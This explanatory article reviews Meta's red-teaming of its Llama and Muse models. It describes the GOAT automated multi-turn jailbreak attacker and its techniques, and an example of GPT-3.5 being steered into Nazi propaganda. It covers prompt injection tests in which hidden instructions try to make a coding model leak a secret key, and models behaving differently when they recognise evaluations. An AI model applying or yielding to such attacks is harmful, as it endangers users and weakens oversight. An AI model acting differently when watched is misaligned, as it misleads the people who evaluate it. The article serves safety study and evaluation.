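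The attacker model's instructions contain a goal and descriptions of seven known techniques, some from human testing and some from published research. Refusal suppression, hypothetical scenarios and role play had all worked for the Llama 3 red team. The other four were:

- Response priming, which tells the target how to begin its answer.
- Topic splitting, which hides the harmful request among harmless tasks.
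- Dual response, which asks for a safe answer and an unsafe one together.
- Opposite intent, which asks for a safe answer and then for its reverse.

At each turn, the attacker model writes an observation about the target's last answer, a thought about progress towards the goal, a strategy for the next message and the message itself. The target receives only the message. The attacker model keeps the whole conversation and its own notes, and can switch or combine techniques. In successful conversations with Llama 3.1, it usually opened with a hypothetical scenario and used a wider mix of techniques by the last turn.

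In one test, the attacker model's goal was to make GPT-3.5 write a poem glorifying the Nazi party. It started with a persona and a fictional setting, avoiding obviously unsafe words. GPT-3.5 wrote a poem, but the attacker model's next output described it as expressing doubt and moral ambiguity. The attacker model then changed the fictional scenario, and GPT-3.5 produced the propaganda. In The Stack's *Meta's GOAT tricks LLMs into writing Nazi poetry during automated red-teaming test*, a Meta spokesperson defended such extreme goals as a well-known practice in research.

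Pavlova and colleagues tested GOAT on the same 100 JailbreakBench goals that Chao and colleagues had used. The goals range from a sexist email about a colleague to malware, so not every success was dangerous. GOAT held ten conversations per goal, each with at most five turns, and Llama 3 70B then judged whether any of the target's answers was unsafe. ASR@10, the share of goals that GOAT reached in at least one of the ten conversations, was 97% for Llama 3.1 8B, 88% for GPT-4-Turbo and 85% for Llama 2 7B. In a July 2025 revision, Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues (2025) report 96% for Llama 3.1 8B, 91% for Llama 3.1 70B and 94% for GPT-4o.

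Llama 2, the oldest Llama model tested, was the hardest to attack. The heavy safety training that made it refuse harmless requests may have helped. It also had the smallest context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. If a conversation filled the window early, GOAT lost its remaining turns.

### What a 97% success rate means

ASR@10 is much higher than the chance that a typical conversation succeeds. Suppose that each attempt at a goal has a 30% chance of success and that the attempts are independent. All ten fail with probability $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%, so at least one succeeds about 97% of the time. For a chance $p$ and $k$ attempts, the formula is:

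$$\text{ASR@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

This example is invented, and GOAT's true chance of success per conversation may not be 30%. Some goals are harder than others, and if attacks succeeded every time on 97 goals and never on the other three, ASR@10 would also be 97%. The measure is useful for judging the risk from a determined attacker, who can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. It is a poor guide to how often an ordinary conversation goes wrong.

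Repeating a harmful request can be enough to make it succeed. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B in their original wording. With one response per request, none succeeded. With 100 responses per request, their stricter judge found at least one success for half of the requests.

Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Ten GOAT conversations of five turns produce up to 50 answers, and the attack counts as a success if the judge labels any of them unsafe. If a judge wrongly flagged 2% of harmless answers, with independent errors, it would flag at least one of 50 harmless answers about 64% of the time. Llama 3 70B's error rate on these conversations may be lower, but even a fairly accurate judge could inflate ASR@10.

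GOAT's success rate against Llama 2 7B was 85% and PAIR's was 4%, but these rates aren't directly comparable because the two tests used different judges and numbers of attempts. When Nguyen and colleagues ran a smaller version of PAIR against the same model, its success rate was 88%, 60% or 8%, depending on how they judged the answers. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken such comparisons to setting two-year survival under one medical treatment against three-year survival under another.

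Pavlova and colleagues made a fairer comparison with Crescendo, an earlier automated method that escalates a conversation gradually. They gave both methods the same attacker model, judge and five-turn limit, and GOAT did better against every target. The limit probably favoured GOAT, because Crescendo needs more turns to build up. GOAT's success rate also rose considerably with more turns, which fits what the Llama 3 red team had found. Some of that rise may occur simply because a longer conversation contains more answers that could count as unsafe.

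The result for Llama 3.1 8B is still serious. Meta had red-teamed and trained the Llama 3.1 models against several of these techniques before release, but an automated attacker that combined them and tried again could get an answer judged unsafe for nearly every goal.

### What GOAT can't find

GOAT depends heavily on its attacker model. Pavlova and colleagues used one trained to help even with harmful requests, because a model with ordinary safety training is less likely to write attacks. The attacker model also has to follow long, complicated instructions. Attacker models sometimes replied to the strategy they had just written instead of carrying it out.

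A capable attacker can also become less effective as targets improve. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models with PAIR, Crescendo and two other methods. More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Early Llama models, including all three sizes of Llama 2, were harder to attack than their capability predicted. The paper did not test GOAT, which works in a similar way to the methods it tested. If Meta kept the same attacker model while its targets improved, a falling success rate might only mean that the attacker had become too weak.

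GOAT's list of seven techniques is fixed during a test. Adding a technique takes only a plain-language description and some examples, with no retraining, but someone has to discover it first. GOAT can combine the seven in ways nobody planned, but it does not learn which combinations succeed. Pavlova and colleagues leave that to future work. Their tests also did not cover the tool-use attacks that Llama 3's human testers had found.

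The five-turn limit came from Llama 2 7B, whose context window holds 4,096 tokens (words and word fragments). Pavlova and colleagues applied the limit to every target for a fair comparison, and saw higher success rates in a few tests with longer conversations. The open-source tool garak, which scans language models for weaknesses, includes a version of GOAT that also stops after five turns by default. Llama 3.1 can take in about 31 times as much text as Llama 2, so five-turn tests reveal little about how well it resists attacks in longer conversations, where Meta expected gradual escalation to be a bigger problem.

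## Meta's reasons for using both, and the evidence for them

Meta has explained its use of people and automation in separate papers and announcements published between 2023 and 2026. Some describe how Meta tested a model it released. Others are research papers that show what Meta's researchers thought automation could do, but not whether the company used it that way.

When Meta announced the first Llama 3 models in April 2024, it wrote that human experts and automated methods both generated adversarial prompts, but it did not explain why it needed both. In its April 2025 announcement of Llama 4, Meta explained that automation covered known areas of risk, which freed expert red teamers to work on newer kinds of attack. Pavlova and colleagues had proposed this division of work in a research paper six months earlier. Meta also named GOAT as part of its testing and described it as simulating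 attackers of medium skill over several turns. The announcement gave no hours, success rates or examples of what either method had found.

Meta gave much more detail about its next family of models. The April 2026 *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* covers the model that then powered Meta's assistant, Meta AI. Unlike Llama, Muse Spark was available at launch only through Meta's own products.

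| Date | Document | Type | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Llama 2 paper | Released model | Red teaming finds rare failures, and testers' observations reveal patterns that scores miss |
| November 2023 | MART, by Ge and colleagues | Research | Writing attacks by hand is costly and slow |
| July 2024 | Llama 3 paper | Released model | Machine-written prompts improve the quality and coverage of training data |
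| October 2024 | GOAT, by Pavlova and colleagues | Research | Automation can test known risks at scale while people explore new ones |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 announcement | Released model | The same division of work, now in use |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark report, by Meta | Released model | Automation finds examples that people could not feasibly find by hand |

### Does automation widen coverage?

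The Llama 3 claim about coverage is plausible in a limited sense. Rainbow Teaming's grid covers combinations of risk and style that annotators might neglect, but it can't add a risk that nobody listed. Researchers can spot an empty cell in the grid, but they can't tell from the results that a risk was left out.

Meta later extended a list of this kind for Muse Spark. It started with StrongREJECT, a public benchmark of harmful requests in six categories, and kept 161 requests where the harm would be serious, an attacker would have a strong motive and a language model would add something to public information. Experienced red teamers then helped write 41 more, and Meta checked that none was too similar to the existing ones. The result, StrongREJECT v2, has 202 requests in ten areas. After people had chosen the requests, Meta used automated attacks to test the model on all of them.

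Automated testing doesn't have to follow a list closely. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, published in July 2026 with an updated model, describes an auditing agent that searches different scenarios for misbehaviour and adapts as it goes. Such an agent could find a kind of failure nobody had named, but a person would still have to recognise it as a failure and decide what the policy should be.

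### People against automated attackers

The GOAT paper cites an outside study as evidence that people get past a model's defences more easily when they can use several turns. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (August 2024), Li and colleagues asked human red teamers to attack models protected by published defences, using harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. The human attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time, while automated single-message attacks had reported success rates below 10% against the same defences. The researchers released 537 of the successful conversations, which contain 2,912 prompts, an average of 5.4 each.

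In Li and colleagues' comparison, only the human attackers could hold a conversation, so the extra turns may explain much of the difference between their results and those of the automated attackers.

GOAT gave an automated attacker those extra turns. Pavlova and colleagues argue that it can simulate testing that people would otherwise do, and its high success rates show that a language model can exploit a conversation. But they tested GOAT on ordinary chat models, not the specially defended ones in Li and colleagues' study, and compared it with another automated method, not with people. The experiments therefore support the claim that automation can imitate the form of a human attack, but they don't show that it is as good as a skilled person.

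Meta came closer to a direct comparison with Muse Spark, because people and automation both attacked Meta AI in its "Thinking" mode, where the model reasons at length before answering. For each of the 202 requests in StrongREJECT v2, the Meta team tried increasingly elaborate attacks and stopped when one worked:

1. The plain request, with no disguise.
2. 23 attack templates that were already public.
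3. 15 combinations or variations of common techniques, and 15 attacks written by a version of Muse Spark without safety training.
4. 16 more sophisticated attacks, some of them a page long.
5. An attacker model that could hold conversations of up to five turns and learn from its failed attempts.

By the end, the automated attacks had succeeded on 52% of the requests.

The human attackers came from an outside company, HandshakeAI, and spent about 149 hours on several versions of the model and the assistant. They could ask other language models for help but couldn't use automated attack methods. They made 58 attempts on Meta AI Thinking, and in each one a tester kept modifying a prompt until it worked or the tester gave up. Nine attempts (16%) succeeded, and Meta agreed that the assistant should have refused in all nine.

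The automated and human figures measure different things, so they don't show that automation was three times as effective. In the automated tests, a request could face about 70 different single-message attacks before the multi-turn attacker started, and one successful attack was enough for the request to count as a success. The human figure is the share of individual attempts that worked. HandshakeAI also concentrated on violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, and self-harm and suicide, while StrongREJECT v2 covered ten areas.

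The automated figure may also be too high. When Meta checked conversations that the original StrongREJECT judge had rated as the clearest successes, up to 30% were false positives, such as answers unrelated to the question. Meta added a second judge to catch these, but it evidently missed some. By July, Meta had revised the judging again and reported a success rate of 25.2% for the original Muse Spark model, down from 44.6% in April. It attributed the fall to fewer false positives. If the figure for Meta AI Thinking fell in the same proportion, it would drop from 52% to about 29%.

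Experienced red teamers supplied strategies for Meta's automated multi-turn attacker, and Meta also gave it methods from real-world jailbreaks. Even a perfectly matched test would therefore have compared people working by hand with software that varied and repeated human methods at scale. The software probably does find more violations in total, but Meta's figures don't show whether a human team with as many tries would find more, or would find different ones.

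### What a discovery costs

Ge and colleagues say manual red teaming is costly because a typical effort needs dozens to hundreds of annotators over several rounds. Pavlova and colleagues call manual testing inefficient and often expensive. Neither paper gives the cost of human or automated testing, and Meta does not appear to have published a cost comparison since.

A useful comparison would have to cover more than the cost of writing a prompt, where software obviously wins:

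$$\text{cost per weakness}=\frac{\text{set-up}+\text{running}+\text{checking}}{\text{distinct, confirmed weaknesses}}$$

Automation adds to every part of the numerator. Senior red teamers have to write out their methods for the attacker model. The attacks also use computing power, and Meta ran the multi-turn attacker last because it used the most. Because the false positive rate is as high as 30%, a person or another model has to check the successes. The denominator counts only distinct weaknesses, because automated attackers tend to repeat one trick.

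The HandshakeAI results suggest that finding violations by hand now takes a lot of time. The 58 attempts averaged 1.62 hours each, about 94 hours in total, and produced nine violations, or about one every ten hours. In the last reported round on the smallest Llama 2 model, testers needed about two and a quarter hours for each successful prompt. The comparison is only a rough guide because the testers, the targets and the way of counting all differ. But if models keep getting harder to break by hand, the argument that automation saves labor will get stronger, even though Meta has never properly made it.

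### Patterns that scores miss

Meta's earliest reason, that red teaming reveals patterns behind the numbers, still looks sound. It doesn't necessarily require human attackers, however.

Meta found that its assistant, Meta AI Thinking, was easier to attack than the bare model, Muse Spark. This was surprising because the assistant had extra protection, including classifiers that filter harmful requests. Before launch, the automated attacks succeeded on 63% of requests to the assistant. An outside test, Scale AI's private FORTRESS benchmark, also found a difference: the assistant's average risk score was 24.0, compared with 20.3 for the bare model.

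The explanation came from reading the model's reasoning. Meta had given the assistant a system prompt, or standing instructions, that made it more willing to help with specific requests. In some cases the model tried to follow both these instructions and the prompt's safety rules, and ended up violating its safety training. After Meta revised the system prompt, the success rate fell from 63% to 52%.

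A score had indicated a problem, but the transcripts were needed to work out what to change. Because those transcripts came from automated attacks, the Llama 2 team's argument most strongly supports reading conversations closely, whether people or programs wrote the attacks.

### Who finds the new risks?

In the Muse Spark report, Meta credits the multi-turn attacker with uncovering rare failures and producing examples that would be "infeasible for humans to discover manually". This comes close to reversing the idea that exploring new risks is a job for people. Meta attributes the attacker's success to more capable models, access to models without safety training and the expertise of senior red teamers.

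Both accounts could be true. People may be better at inventing a technique or noticing a new type of harm, and software better at finding the unusual wording that makes a known technique work. But checking either account would require a list of weaknesses showing whether people, automation or both found each one, and Meta hasn't published one. The Muse Spark report doesn't indicate whether the automated attacks had already exposed the weaknesses behind HandshakeAI's nine successes. Meta could have checked by running its automated attacks on those nine requests and giving the human testers some requests on which only automation had succeeded.

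HandshakeAI did provide good evidence on the narrower question of whether the fixes worked. After Meta improved the system, the testers retried 34 lines of attack that had succeeded against earlier versions, rewriting their prompts and changing tactics as they went. Only two still produced disallowed content. This was a harder test than Meta's re-tests of Llama 2, which reused old prompts.

The July report contains no comparable human test of Muse Spark 1.1. For jailbreaks in conversation, Meta relied on its automated attacks and on FORTRESS, which it lists under "Third-Party Red Teaming". After Meta trained the model to resist such automated attacks, they succeeded on 0.5% of the StrongREJECT v2 requests, a large improvement on 25.2%. A new group of human testers would have been most informative at that point, because a model that resists familiar attacks may still fail against new ones,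 as the 39% result for Rainbow Teaming showed.

The same report shows how much the results depend on which tests people think to run. It covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else, such as an email or a web page. Meta ran these tests with an adaptation of GOAT, which had done better than fixed attacks in the tests on Muse Spark. On AgentDojo, an established benchmark of everyday tasks such as banking and travel booking, the adapted attacker succeeded against Muse Spark 1.1 only 0.7% of the time on the first attempt and 2.5% within five attempts.

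Meta then built a new benchmark, SWE-PI, for models that write software. The attacker hid instructions in a project's files and tried to make the model leak a secret key. None of the attacks worked on a set of short, handcrafted tasks. On longer and more realistic tasks, with the instructions in documentation that the model routinely reads, 24.2% of attacks worked on the first attempt and 68.2% within five. The attacks on both benchmarks were automated, but Meta's researchers found the weakness because they chose to test a different setting. This gives some support for leaving the search for new risks to people.

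Meta has since invited many more people to look for problems. In September 2026 it launched Muse, a personal agent that can work with a user's email and calendar. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) credits improvements before launch to use by Meta's own staff, "agentic red teaming", and problems that security researchers found in a private bug bounty programme. Meta opened the programme to everyone on launch day, with rewards of up to $300,000, including up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user. Because a bounty pays only for results, it can attract people with very different skills without Meta having to hire them. The size of the rewards suggests that Meta still expects outsiders to find serious problems that its own testing has missed.

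Meta's next model followed in October. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) presents it as the most capable series so far, designed to keep working through long tasks. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Meta could not rule out that the model would pose a high risk of chemical and biological misuse without safeguards, but rated the remaining risk with them as moderate or lower. Meta promised a full report with more safety evaluations "soon".

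### The limits Meta admits

In the Llama 3 paper, Meta conceded that no testing is guaranteed to find every risk. It warned that the model might still produce harmful content, particularly in languages other than English or when a skilled attacker wrote the prompts. It also acknowledged that outsiders could not reproduce its internal safety scores.

Meta repeated the first point for Muse Spark in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which describes testing against thousands of scenarios but adds that "no evaluation is exhaustive" and that automated systems therefore monitor live traffic for unexpected problems. Meta could not monitor downloaded copies of Llama in this way.

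Scores are only a little easier to reproduce than before. StrongREJECT v2 is internal to Meta, and the Meta report gives no figures for the company's broader tests of content safety. The report does name the competing models, which the Llama 3 paper did not, and it includes results from outside companies' private tests. Comparisons between models remain rough because, although Meta arranged to have optional safety filters on competitors' models turned off, some models had other protections it couldn't remove.

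Newer models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, a problem that the Llama papers barely discuss. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Muse Spark showed more awareness of being evaluated than any model it had previously tested. Meta investigated and found evidence that this awareness had affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or influenced the decision to launch. When Meta later gave versions of Muse Spark 1.1 harmful tasks from the public benchmark AgentHarm, about 10% of the reasoning traces mentioned that the scenario might be a safety test or that the request might not be genuine. The clues included artificial-looking tool results and hints in the prompts. A person improvising a believable conversation might arouse less suspicion than a standard test, which would be another reason to keep human testers,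 though Meta hasn't offered it.
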